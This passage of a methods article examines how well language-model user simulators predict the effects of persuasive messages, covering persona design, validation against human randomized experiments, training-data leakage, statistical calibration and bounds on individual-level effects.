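The procedure can also give Ana a trait she doesn't have. One of the 20 recommender questions is "How easily are you influenced by others' opinions?" If the random pick comes from a run in which the ten-minute message led the simulator to portray Ana as gullible, the new description makes her gullible in both conditions. This removes the drift, but the simulation then estimates the message's effect on someone other than Ana. Random picks suit Lin and colleagues' goal of estimating an average over a population. An auditor who wants a verdict about Ana should take the trait from information she gave before she saw the message.

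### When a stated trait distorts the choice

Writing a trait into the prompt holds it constant, but it can also make the simulated user give that trait too much weight, an effect psychologists call focalism. Gui and Toubia tried to stop the price of Coca-Cola from affecting the imagined price of its competitor by stating that the competitor cost $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than $8.26 and never when it cost more, although real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price.

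Gui and Toubia also tested how much detail a persona should contain, using the Twin-2K-500 participants, who had answered the same pricing questions. They started with demographic facts and added psychological measures in stages. The error below is the average gap between simulated and human purchase probabilities.

| Characteristics in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 (demographics) | 0.225 |
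| 15 (adding reluctance to spend money) | 0.097 |
| 18 (up to risk aversion) | 0.141 |
| 21 (up to numeracy) | 0.171 |
| 25 (up to environmental attitudes) | 0.203 |
| 30 (adding Big Five personality traits) | 0.193 |

A single relevant trait more than halved the error, and most of the traits added later undid the gain. Because the traits were added in a fixed order, the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of particular ones, such as risk aversion. It does suggest that some of the movement in the estimates in Lin and colleagues' early rounds may have come from new traits becoming too prominent rather than from drift.

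The remedy also works poorly for ordinary people, because most of them have no strong leaning on most traits. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that describe a user as having no strong leaning on a trait. They changed one trait of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice moved, such as the colour of a phone case. They counted a shift of more than 0.15 in total variation as a failure. The results below cover 477 scenarios and five open models.

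| What the prompt states about the unrelated trait | Scenarios with a failure, by model |
|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0% to 3.6% |
| No preference | 37.7% to 76.3% |

Other factors can affect the choice more with a statement of neutrality than with a definite preference, because a definite preference largely settles the choice. Ren and colleagues varied traits, not messages, but if their result also holds when messages vary, an auditor could not hold Ana's character constant by describing her as neither gullible nor stubborn.

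Their work also weakens the negative control check. In 515 of 800 tests on separately written questions, a model correctly reported the stated neutrality at least 90% of the time, but its choices still shifted. In one experiment, they randomly assigned brochure colours to two investment funds and told the models that the user had no colour preference. The estimated effect of a taste for risk on choosing the volatile fund was 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure and 69.5 when it had the muted one. Three of the five models accounted for the gap, and two of those three reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 97% of the time. Control questions that ask for a choice may therefore reveal drift that doesn't show up in answers about the trait.

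Ren and colleagues traced most of the unwanted influence to the point where the model compares the options. They blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, between the options and the description of the trait they had varied. This reduced the shifts in unrelated choices by 72% to 88%. But it also left, on average, only 2.9% of the trait's intended effect on relevant choices, so in these models the same route carries both the intended and the unwanted influence.

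### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia instead recommend revealing the experiment's design to the model. The prompt "The product is priced at $5. Do you buy it?" can describe a shop that happens to charge $5 (a prediction question) or a researcher who set the price at $5 (an intervention question). If the two questions have different answers, a model that always gives the same response to this prompt must get one of them wrong, however good it is.

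The revised prompt told the model that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the price was drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the experiment. This reduced the error in purchase probabilities for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The reductions ranged from 1% to more than 60%.

It also helped after fine-tuning. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on human answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In one version, they added Amazon purchase records to the training data, which don't show when customers decided against buying.

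| Training data | Error, design hidden throughout | Error, design revealed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records | 0.233 | 0.120 |

For the fine-tuned models, revealing the design made the most difference when the training data included the misleading records. Training on human answers still achieved far more than the new prompt alone.

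The new prompt also changed the model's role from customer to expert and gave the price range, so the gains may not come from the information about randomization. Because the range ran from zero to twice the regular price, the model could infer the regular price. The measure of success was response fidelity at each price, not the accuracy of the predicted effect of a price change.

For the warranty, such a prompt would state that the shop tosses a coin to choose between the two texts and that Ana doesn't know this. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the researcher expects. A model that receives both texts could respond similarly and predict a large effect because the ten-minute message looks like a pressure tactic. Gui and Toubia's experiments varied only prices, so they provide no evidence on how large this distortion would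 be.

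## Testing average effects against human randomized experiments

Lin and colleagues lacked human results with which to check their simulated effects. A randomized experiment on people supplies them, though only for averages. Researchers usually start from an experiment that somebody has already completed:

1. Write profiles of simulated participants who resemble the people in the experiment.
2. Give them the texts of all the experiment's conditions, one per run, and ask the original outcome question.
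3. Subtract the mean simulated answer in the control condition from the mean in each treatment condition.
4. Compare these simulated effects with the effects observed in people.

Over many experiments, this produces a list of paired effects. How good the simulator looks then depends on how the researcher scores the pairs.

### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar and Hewitt's team built the best-known collection for such tests, an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people of various ages, education levels and political views in each condition, and the effects in its simulated responses correlated strongly with the real ones. The team's working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects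 and reported a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as that for people's forecasts of the same results.

The simulated effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz. Bickley says that averaging the model's forecasts with the human ones gave better predictions than either alone, so their mistakes must have been partly different.

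GPT-4 was less accurate on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though it still matched the accuracy of experts' pooled forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome at once. Interventions with the same goal often have similar effects, which are harder to rank than the effects of the 70 unrelated experiments in the first archive. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

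### Effects that people did not show

Researchers also count how often a simulation reproduces the original experiment's findings. In the largest such count, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 randomly selected studies from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

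Suppose a regulator simulates 200 messages, of which 100 change people's beliefs. At those rates, the simulation flags 81 of the effective messages and 83 of the ineffective ones. Only 49% of the 164 flagged messages are effective, compared with 50% of all 200, so the flag doesn't help her find effective messages. The example may somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because the 81% and 83% rates are maxima that may come from different models, and some of the human null results may be real effects that a small experiment missed.

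Statistical significance is a poor criterion for simulations because researchers can create as many simulated participants as they like. Suppose a message has no effect on people, but the simulator wrongly gives it an effect of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 20 among simulated answers. With 100 simulated participants per condition, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the false effect would probably not be significant. With 10,000 per condition, the standard error is 0.28 points, and the false effect would be highly significant. Adding simulated participants makes the estimate of the simulator's own effect more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the effect on people.

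Success also depends on the subject matter. Hullman and colleagues note that Cui's replication rate fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The hardest experiments to reproduce were those in which several people interacted. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine results, and the smallest reproduced only three.

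### Fine-tuning on past experiments

The SocSci210 dataset, which Kolluri and colleagues used to fine-tune their models, contains 1,194 experimental conditions and 1,197 outcome questions. In studies absent from the training data, their best model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, matched human answers 26% more closely than the same model before fine-tuning and 13% more closely than GPT-4o. When the training data included some of a study's conditions, the match on the remaining conditions improved by 71%.

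These percentages refer to Wasserstein distances between simulated and human answers within each condition, not to effects. Kolluri and colleagues chose this measure because any statistic an experimenter might compute depends on those distributions, but only a very close match would guarantee accurate effects. They report that the distance is typically 0.2 of the answer scale for uniform guessing and 0.1 for the best match that the noise in the human samples allows. With a distance of 0.1 in each condition, the effect could still be wrong by up to 0.2 of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, that is an error of 1.2 points, while an effect of 0.3 points would be respectable.

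The 71% improvement is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model trained on half of a study's conditions has learned how the participants generally answer the outcome question. It could use that knowledge to match their answers in a new condition without predicting the new message's effect.

### Headlines and advertisements

The Upworthy Research Archive records how often readers clicked on different headlines for the same story in thousands of A/B tests, the randomized experiments that companies run on their products. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) had GPT-4o-mini predict a typical user's click rate for each headline. The predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. Headlines are a favourable case because, as Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out, the treatments are short texts of one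 kind, and models' training data includes a great deal about what makes headlines engaging.

Amazon researchers found the opposite error when they simulated 67 past tests of marketing material with an off-the-shelf model (Hut and Masoero, 2026, *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*). In each test, 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant's profile, chose whether to click under both conditions. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests, but its average error was several times the size of a typical real effect.

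Hut and Masoero also checked whether the simulation would have led to the same business decision. They classed each version as worth launching, harmful or inconclusive, based on the probability that its effect was positive. The simulated and real classifications agreed in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. Because the simulated effects were inflated, the estimates were badly overconfident and few tests were classed as inconclusive.

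### Why effects come out too large or too small

Whether a model understates or exaggerates an effect depends partly on the setting and on how the researcher asks the question. GPT-4o-mini understated the effects of headlines, but in Li and Ji's cross-national test it exaggerated the effects of climate messages on belief.

A simulated customer reads the whole prompt, which contains little besides her profile and the advertisement, whereas a real customer may never look at the advertisement. If only a quarter of customers notice it, a model that perfectly predicts how attentive customers react will still overestimate the average effect fourfold. Hut and Masoero describe a similar tendency, in which simulated customers respond more decisively than real ones when little is at stake. Inattention could also explain inflated effects in simulations of survey experiments, since participants in online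 surveys skim.

The Spotify researchers asked the model to predict a click rate, not to act as a reader who clicks or doesn't. Two headlines for the same story are often much alike, so a model that can't tell which is better may reasonably predict similar rates for both. This would shrink the predicted effects, though the Upworthy test does not isolate this cause.

The unit of measurement can add to the inflation. Low variation among simulated answers enlarges standardized effects, and a high baseline click rate enlarges effects measured in percentage points. If simulated customers click 20% of the time and real ones 2%, a banner that increases clicks by a tenth in both settings adds 2 percentage points in the simulation and 0.2 in reality.

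### A perfect correlation with the wrong magnitudes

As with answers, distortions that affect every message alike don't change the correlation. Suppose four messages raise people's estimate of the breakdown risk by 0, 1, 2 and 5 points, and four simulators predict the following.

| Simulator | Predicted effects | Correlation | Slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every effect | 0, 2, 4, 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
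| Shrinks effects to 40% | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Adds 2 points | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always predicts zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 2 |

The slope is how many points the human effect rises for each point of simulated effect. It is below 1 when the simulator exaggerates differences between messages and above 1 when it understates them. The third simulator has a correlation and slope of 1, yet it predicts an effect for a message that has none.

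A simulator that doubles every effect is as far from the truth as one that always predicts zero, because both are wrong on each message by the size of the true effect. Doubling matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether an effect exceeds a threshold, but much less to someone who only wants to find the most effective of several messages, because it preserves their ranking. Such a ranking could also help someone who intends harm. Ashokkumar and Hewitt's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, and Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose among existing ones.

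An audit should report several other scores alongside correlation. The share of effects with the correct sign shows whether the simulator at least separates helpful messages from harmful ones. The slope relating simulated to human effects shows whether the simulator systematically overstates or understates effects, and the mean absolute error in the original units shows how far off a typical prediction is. The false-positive rate is the share of messages with no meaningful effect in humans for which the simulator predicts one. It needs a minimum effect size fixed in advance, because with enough simulated participants almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

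### The human result is an estimate too

As in Li and Ji's experiment, sampling error in the human effects limits the score that even a perfect simulator can reach. With two groups of 200 people, the standard error of a standardized effect is about 0.10 standard deviations. If the true effects in a collection vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest correlation that even a perfect simulator could expect is

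√(0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²)) ≈ 0.83.

A simulator scoring 0.80 there would be close to the ceiling, whereas the same score on very large experiments would leave room for improvement.

For squared errors, the correction is simple. If the simulated effect is s, the observed human effect is h and its standard error is SE, the average squared difference (s − h)² equals the squared error against the true effect plus SE². Both Hut and Masoero and Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, therefore average

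(s − h)² − SE²

over their experiments. The result estimates how far the predictions are from the true effects. It can be negative for a single experiment, so it is meaningful only as an average.

Counts of reproduced verdicts also have a ceiling. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a second sample of people would reproduce its significant result only 80% of the time. A simulator that reproduced 81% of such results would have done as well as a repetition with people, at least on the real effects.

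### When the model has already seen the result

A language model that read about an experiment during training can recall the result instead of predicting it, a problem known as training-data leakage. A simulator that benefits from leakage will do worse on new messages, which are the ones an auditor needs it for. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of them, the Stanford study, compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with human forecasts of the same results.

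The Stanford team checked for leakage by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation was still high, at 0.90 in the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, so leakage can't explain GPT-4's success on them. Fine-tuning can introduce leakage, however. The Stanford archive and SocSci210 both drew on experiments supported by the US National Science Foundation, so a model fine-tuned on SocSci210 may have trained on some of the archive's experiments.

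Testing only on experiments completed after a model's training cutoff is safer than relying on publication dates, since results often circulate in talks and drafts before publication. But this leaves the fewest eligible experiments for the newest models. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested models that predict clinical trial outcomes. Its test set contained no usable comparisons after Claude Sonnet 5's cutoff and only five after Claude Haiku 4.5's.

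When the full range of messages is known, an auditor can also handle leakage by random sampling. For example, the auditor could list all 200 combinations of product, deadline and wording that a shop uses, pick 40 at random, and test those on people. The simulator's accuracy on the 40 estimates its accuracy on all 200, even if it has memorized some of the messages. Hullman and colleagues describe this design, which Manning and Horton applied to economic games. The estimate does not extend to messages outside the list.

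### Tests of 2026 models and what a good test needs

Vivalt ran the largest test of recent models on results released after their cutoffs. She gave the models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomized experiments, and asked them to predict the effect of each treatment. For GPT-6 Astra, the comparison covers 862 effects from 21 papers first released in May 2026 or later. The table gives mean squared errors on that set, in squared standard deviations. The second column excludes effects without a standard error, leaving 538 effects from 19 papers.

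| Prediction | Squared error | Squared error after removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

After the correction, Astra's squared error is 62% lower than the error from predicting zero. The slope for its forecasts is 0.86, so it mostly avoids the large overestimates that GPT-4 made with simulated participants. Its typical error is still about 0.12 standard deviations (the square root of 0.0145), enough to hide the effect of many messages. The differences among the newest models are small, and a few badly predicted papers account for much of the error.

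The models forecast the effects directly, without playing participants or producing individual answers, so the test shows that a recent model can predict average effects fairly well but doesn't validate the model as a user simulator. The slope near 1 suggests that some of the inflation in earlier work came from having the model act out each participant, although the two tests also used different models and experiments. An auditor who needs only an average effect could ask the model to forecast it instead of running a simulation.

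Vivalt took several precautions that tests of simulators should copy. She excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in any form, and asked the models to flag results they recalled. The models flagged none from the 39 papers she kept, but did recognize some from papers she had excluded. Reviewers matched questions to published results without seeing the forecasts. She also compared the models with simple baselines, including the mean effect in other papers.

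A further baseline shows whether the model uses the treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* compares predictions with and without a description of the treatment. Hiding the treatment lowered a large model's score only from 0.570 to 0.462, so about four fifths of the score came from other information, such as the disease and the design of the trial. For two smaller models, the treatment's contribution was barely detectable. The equivalent in persuasion research would be to give the model the topic, population and outcome but withhold the message. If its predictions stay just as accurate, the model has learned which topics people change their minds about and can't help judge the message.

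The researcher should also register her simulated effects, with the model version and prompt, before anyone knows the human results. Otherwise she can try many prompts and keep the one that best matches them. Li and Ji's results show how much effects can vary with the prompt. She should also report accuracy separately for each outcome and type of intervention. High average accuracy over 70 experiments is weak evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of false deadlines if none of the experiments used one.

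### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Passing such a test is not enough to justify using the simulator in a new study. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using human data. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human results agree in one setting, then uses simulated participants in place of people in a related one. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects human answers in the new study and uses them to correct the simulation.

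They consider the heuristic approach suitable for exploration, such as choosing which messages to test on people, but not for confirming an effect. Their main concern is that small errors may differ between conditions. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. An analysis using those labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

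One widely used form of calibration is prediction-powered inference. To estimate a mean, it combines a small human sample with a large simulated one:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Y_i − λ [(1/n) Σ f(X_i) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i)].

- Y_i is the actual answer of person i, and n is the number of people. The first term is the ordinary human average.
- f(X_i) is the simulator's answer for that same person, based on her profile X_i and the condition she saw.
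- f(X̃_i) is the simulator's answer for one of N further profiles from the same population, for whom there is no human answer.
- λ sets how much weight the simulator gets. At 0 the estimate ignores it, and the researcher chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

The term in brackets compares simulated answers for the people in the sample with simulated answers for the wider population. If the sample's answers are higher, this suggests that the sample happens to contain people who give high answers. To estimate an effect, one applies the formula to each condition and subtracts the results. The following example uses the washing-machine message and λ = 1.

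| | Neutral text | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people per condition, actual mean | 49 | 54 |
| The same people, simulated mean | 55 | 65 |
| 10,000 further profiles, simulated mean | 56 | 64 |
| Corrected mean | 49 − (55 − 56) = 50 | 54 − (65 − 64) = 53 |

The human data alone give an effect of 5 points, the large simulation gives 8, and the corrected estimate is 3. The simulator's answers are 6 points too high in one condition and 11 in the other, but these errors appear in both simulated means and cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The method therefore works without an accurate simulator, but it requires that the extra profiles come from the same population as the human sample and that nobody trained the simulator on these data.

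But the method is less useful when the simulator is inaccurate. With a very large N and the best λ, n people give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) people would without a simulator, where r is the correlation between simulated and actual answers within a condition. At a correlation of 0.2, about what the Columbia mega-study found for its digital twins across all conditions, 1,000 people would be equivalent to about 1,040. At Wang and colleagues' median of 0.028 within conditions, they would be equivalent to 1,001. Halving the number of people needed would require a correlation of about 0.71.

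Results in practice have been better than that but still modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two social surveys. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such estimators improve precision, including versions that tune the correction separately for each condition.

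Leakage can undermine a related technique, using model predictions to reduce noise within a trial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) explains that the effect estimate stays unbiased only if the predictions are independent of who received the treatment. A model that had seen participants' later outcomes could break this condition, because those outcomes partly reflect the treatment.

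### Calibrating for a message nobody has tested

Prediction-powered inference needs people in both conditions of the new experiment, so it can't replace the experiment. Persson and colleagues examine a more ambitious approach. They use past experiments to estimate how simulated answers relate to human ones, then apply that relationship to a new simulation. The simulated answer serves as a surrogate, as cholesterol does when medical researchers measure it in place of heart attacks. This is valid if two assumptions hold.

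**Surrogacy** means that the simulated answer captures everything about the treatment that matters for the human answer. Suppose the simulator predicts a 30% chance of buying the warranty for two similar customers, one after the neutral description and the other after the ten-minute message. Surrogacy fails if real customers like the second buy more often than those like the first because the deadline adds pressure that the simulated answer doesn't reflect. **Comparability** means that the relationship between simulated and human answers is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

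On the Upworthy headlines, whether this approach worked depended on the method. In held-out tests, a linear correction gave an estimate 3.8 standard errors from the human effect, while two machine-learning methods that were more flexible came within sampling error of it. Passing this check supports the two assumptions for headlines similar to the old ones, but cannot establish them for a new kind of message. Spotify concludes that replacing people is hardest to justify where it would be most useful, and adds that a correction fitted to one model may fail when the provider updates that model.

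Another problem is that random variation in the model's output flattens a straight line fitted to single simulated answers, which shrinks the calibrated effect. When repeated runs for one person vary as much as the model's average answers vary between people and conditions, the line has half its proper slope. Averaging ten runs per person raises the slope to 91% of its proper value. This variation does not explain why the uncalibrated predictions recovered only 39% of the effect, because it cancels out in a comparison of large-group means.

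Hut and Masoero tried a correction that uses only customers' behaviour before the experiment. They had the model simulate that earlier period and adjusted its click probabilities to match what customers had done. No one had seen the new banner yet, so these data contain no information about how customers react to it. In 16 of the tests, the correction reduced the squared error of the estimated effects about 77-fold. However, most of the real effects were small, so a correction that shrank every estimate towards zero would also have done well.

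None of these corrections validates an individual effect. Hut and Masoero's simulator produced an effect for each of its 1,000 customers per test, but only the average had a human result to compare it with. In the washing-machine example, the correction lowers the average effect from 8 points to 3. Subtracting 5 from every customer's simulated effect would be right only if the simulator were wrong by the same amount for everyone. Suppose the message moves half the customers by 6 points and the rest not at all. The true average is still 3, but subtracting 5 from Ana's simulated effect of 8 would give 3, when her real effect is either 6 or 0.

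## What experiments can reveal about one person's effect

The washing-machine message's effect on Ana, whether 6 points or 0, is the difference between two potential outcomes, and an experiment records only one of them for each person. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end shows her score, but nobody can know what she would have scored after a year on the standard programme.

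Holland describes two ways to make progress anyway. One is to run a randomized experiment, which estimates the average effect over a population rather than the effect on any individual. The other is to assume that something stays constant. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch turned it on, because she assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. She would have less reason to assume this if the light had been flickering all evening.

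The most convenient assumption of this kind in persuasion research is that a message has the same effect on everyone, so the average effect is also Ana's effect. Holland points out that a researcher can partly check this by estimating the effect in several subgroups. The assumption is false if the subgroup effects differ, but it may also be false if they agree, because the effect may vary among people within each subgroup.

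### Ten customers or forty

Suppose a shop runs a very large randomized experiment in which 50% of customers buy the warranty after neutral information and 60% buy it after a pressure message. The average effect is 10 percentage points. The table shows three ways 100 customers could produce these figures.

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy either way | 50 | 20 | 10 |
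| Would buy only after the message | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Would buy only after neutral information | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Would not buy either way | 40 | 10 | 0 |

In the first column, the message turns 10 people into buyers and deters nobody. In the second, it turns 40 into buyers and deters 30. The purchase rates are the same in every column.

The limits follow from the two rates. Let b be the share of customers who would buy only after the message, and c the share who would buy only after neutral information. Customers who would buy either way count towards both rates, so they drop out when one rate is subtracted from the other. That leaves b − c = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Since c can't be negative, b is at least 0.1. And b can't exceed 0.5, because these customers all belong to the 50% who don't buy after neutral information. In general, if P₁ is the purchase rate after the message and P₀ the rate after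 neutral information,

max(0, P₁ − P₀) ≤ b ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀).

Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that these bounds are as narrow as the experiment allows. More participants would make the 50% and 60% estimates more precise, but the message could still have turned anywhere between 10% and 50% of people into buyers.

### Simulators that agree on the averages and disagree about people

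A simulator that reproduces the first column and one that reproduces the second both predict purchase rates of 50% and 60%, so no comparison with the experiment can distinguish them. Yet the message changes the decisions of 10 out of 100 customers in the first simulator and 70 out of 100 in the second.

Laudy (2026) states in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* that two simulators with the same distribution of outcomes in each condition pass the same tests, even if they pair each person's outcomes differently. In his numerical example, outcomes are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 under treatment, a mean of 5 without it, and a standard deviation of 2 in both conditions. If each person's two outcomes correlate at 0.9, the treatment benefits 87% of people. If they correlate at −0.5, it benefits 61% and harms 39%. Less regular pairings could lower the share who benefit to about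 20%.

If answers are more spread out in one condition of an experiment than in the other, the effects must differ between people. For example, if the standard deviation of answers is 20 points after neutral information and 26 after the message, the standard deviation of the individual effects is between 6 and 46 points.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that simulation escapes the problem because a researcher can always observe the same simulated subject under any treatment. She does observe both outputs, but how they pair up depends on how she runs the model. Suppose she runs the two conditions separately, and a persona buys in 50% of runs after neutral information and 60% after the message. The runs are independent, so the persona buys only after the message in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and only after neutral information in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. She would get these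 figures whichever column of the table described real customers.

Laudy lists ways to avoid this random pairing, such as asking for both answers in one prompt, fixing the random seed, or generating a detailed profile first and deriving both answers from it. He stresses that these methods impose a pairing but give no evidence that people's outcomes pair up the same way. Averaging many runs also avoids the random pairing, but the resulting 10-point difference is the average effect among everyone who fits the description.

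### Subgroups narrow the range

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about customers can tighten the bounds. Suppose half of the customers in the experiment are in a hurry, and the shop recorded this before showing them anything.

| Customers | Buy after neutral information | Buy after the message | Effect | Would buy only after the message |
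|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 20% | 70% | +50 | 50% to 70% |
| Not in a hurry | 80% | 50% | −30 | 0% to 20% |
| All | 50% | 60% | +10 | 25% to 45% |

The overall purchase rates are unchanged, but the range in the last column has narrowed from 10–50% to 25–45%. The subgroup effects also show that the message put off at least 30% of the unhurried customers, which cannot be seen from the average. Partial knowledge of which variables influence which can narrow such bounds further, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

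An experiment can also test a simulator's subgroup effects directly, but the number of subgroups soon exceeds what any experiment can afford. Ten yes/no characteristics already define 1,024 of them, as *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) points out. Shao and colleagues calculate how many people a human experiment needs before it can confirm that a simulated effect lies within a margin δ of the human one. With δ in standard deviations, each condition needs more than

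2 × (1.645/δ)²

people. For a margin of 0.10 that is about 540, or 1,080 for two conditions, so checking all 1,024 subgroups would take about 1.1 million people. Even then, a simulator would pass only if its predictions matched the observed effects almost exactly.

Comparing even two subgroups also requires a large sample. If N people are split evenly between two conditions and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The difference between the effects in two halves of the sample has twice that standard error, 4σ/√N. Detecting a difference between subgroups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large. With σ = 20, about 1,400 people give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points. The same chance of detecting a 1.5-point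 difference between the effects in the two halves takes about 22,000.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment in which 1,523 participants covered about four topics each. After correction for multiple tests, none of five characteristics that might affect receptiveness, such as trust in language models, significantly predicted who moved towards the model's position. The sample may have been too small to detect such relationships.

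### Sorting people by their predicted effects

A more economical test forms the subgroups from the simulator's own predictions. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, developed the method for machine-learning models. Applied to a simulator, it works as follows:

1. Before the experiment, predict the message's effect on each participant from information collected in advance, averaging several runs.
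2. Rank the participants by predicted effect and divide them into equal groups.
3. Randomly assign participants to the message or to neutral information.
4. Within each group, subtract the purchase rate after neutral information from the rate after the message.
5. Compare this observed effect with the average prediction for the group.

The table shows one simulator's predictions, in percentage points, and two results that the experiment might have.

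| Quarter of participants | Mean predicted effect | Observed effect, result A | Observed effect, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predictions | −20 | −14 | 9 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Third | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Highest predictions | 40 | 34 | 10 |

The average effect is 10 points in every column. In result A, the observed effect rises by 0.8 points for every predicted point, so the simulator's predictions capture real differences between people but exaggerate them slightly. In result B, the message works about equally well in all four quarters, so the predictions don't help identify who responds.

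Result B would not show that everyone responds alike, because a simulator that sorted people by a different characteristic might still find large differences. The observed effects could also fall as the predictions rise, if the simulator ranks people in reverse order. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) allows for this by making no assumption about the order of the group effects.

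Researchers who train a prediction model on the experiment have to keep the training data separate from the test data. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) analyses this procedure. If the simulator has never had access to the experiment's outcomes, every participant can be used for testing. With four groups and a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, Shao's formula gives a minimum of about 4,300 people instead of 1.1 million.

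The same data yield a targeting curve, which shows how many purchases the shop gains as it sends the message to more customers. Suppose the shop has 400 customers and shows them the message in order of predicted effect, highest first. Under result A, it gains 34 purchases from the top quarter, 52 from the top half, 54 from the top three quarters and 40 from everyone. Choosing customers at random would gain 10, 20, 30 and 40. The area between the two curves, which marketers call the Qini measure, summarizes the value of the ranking. The curve depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. An auditor could use the ranking to find the customers most at risk, but a shop could also use it to choose whom to pressure.

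A simulator can pass these tests and still be wrong about some people in a group. The 34-point effect in the top quarter would arise if 80% of those customers were in a hurry and 20% were not (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30). For one in five of them, the simulator would have predicted a strong push towards buying, even though the message makes customers who aren't in a hurry less likely to buy on average.

### Language models tested on who responds

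Few studies have tested whether language models predict differences in how people respond. The most direct evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who found that people moved further if they had underestimated public support for climate action more. Their Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulation reproduced the size of this difference. In their second experiment, with 3,361 people in 11 countries, the slope was −0.096 in the simulation and −0.081 in the human data. Three smaller models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) got the direction right in the American experiment, but their slopes were at most a quarter of the human one.

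This difference may be unusually easy to predict. People who move part of the way towards a stated figure move further if they start further from it, so a simulator needs little information about them beyond their starting points. In the second experiment, the simulated slope for the intention to discuss climate change was −0.032 and the human slope was 0.036, and the simulation failed the equivalence test. The human slope was barely larger than its standard error.

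In Li and Ji's main experiment, differences between countries accounted for about 1% of the variation in the models' response errors but 12% to 16% of the variation in their effect errors. The effects a simulator predicts can be much less reliable in some countries than in others, even when its answers are about equally accurate. Some of the variation in effect errors between countries could be noise, because all 11 interventions in a country share one control group, and a chance error in that group shifts all the estimated effects together.

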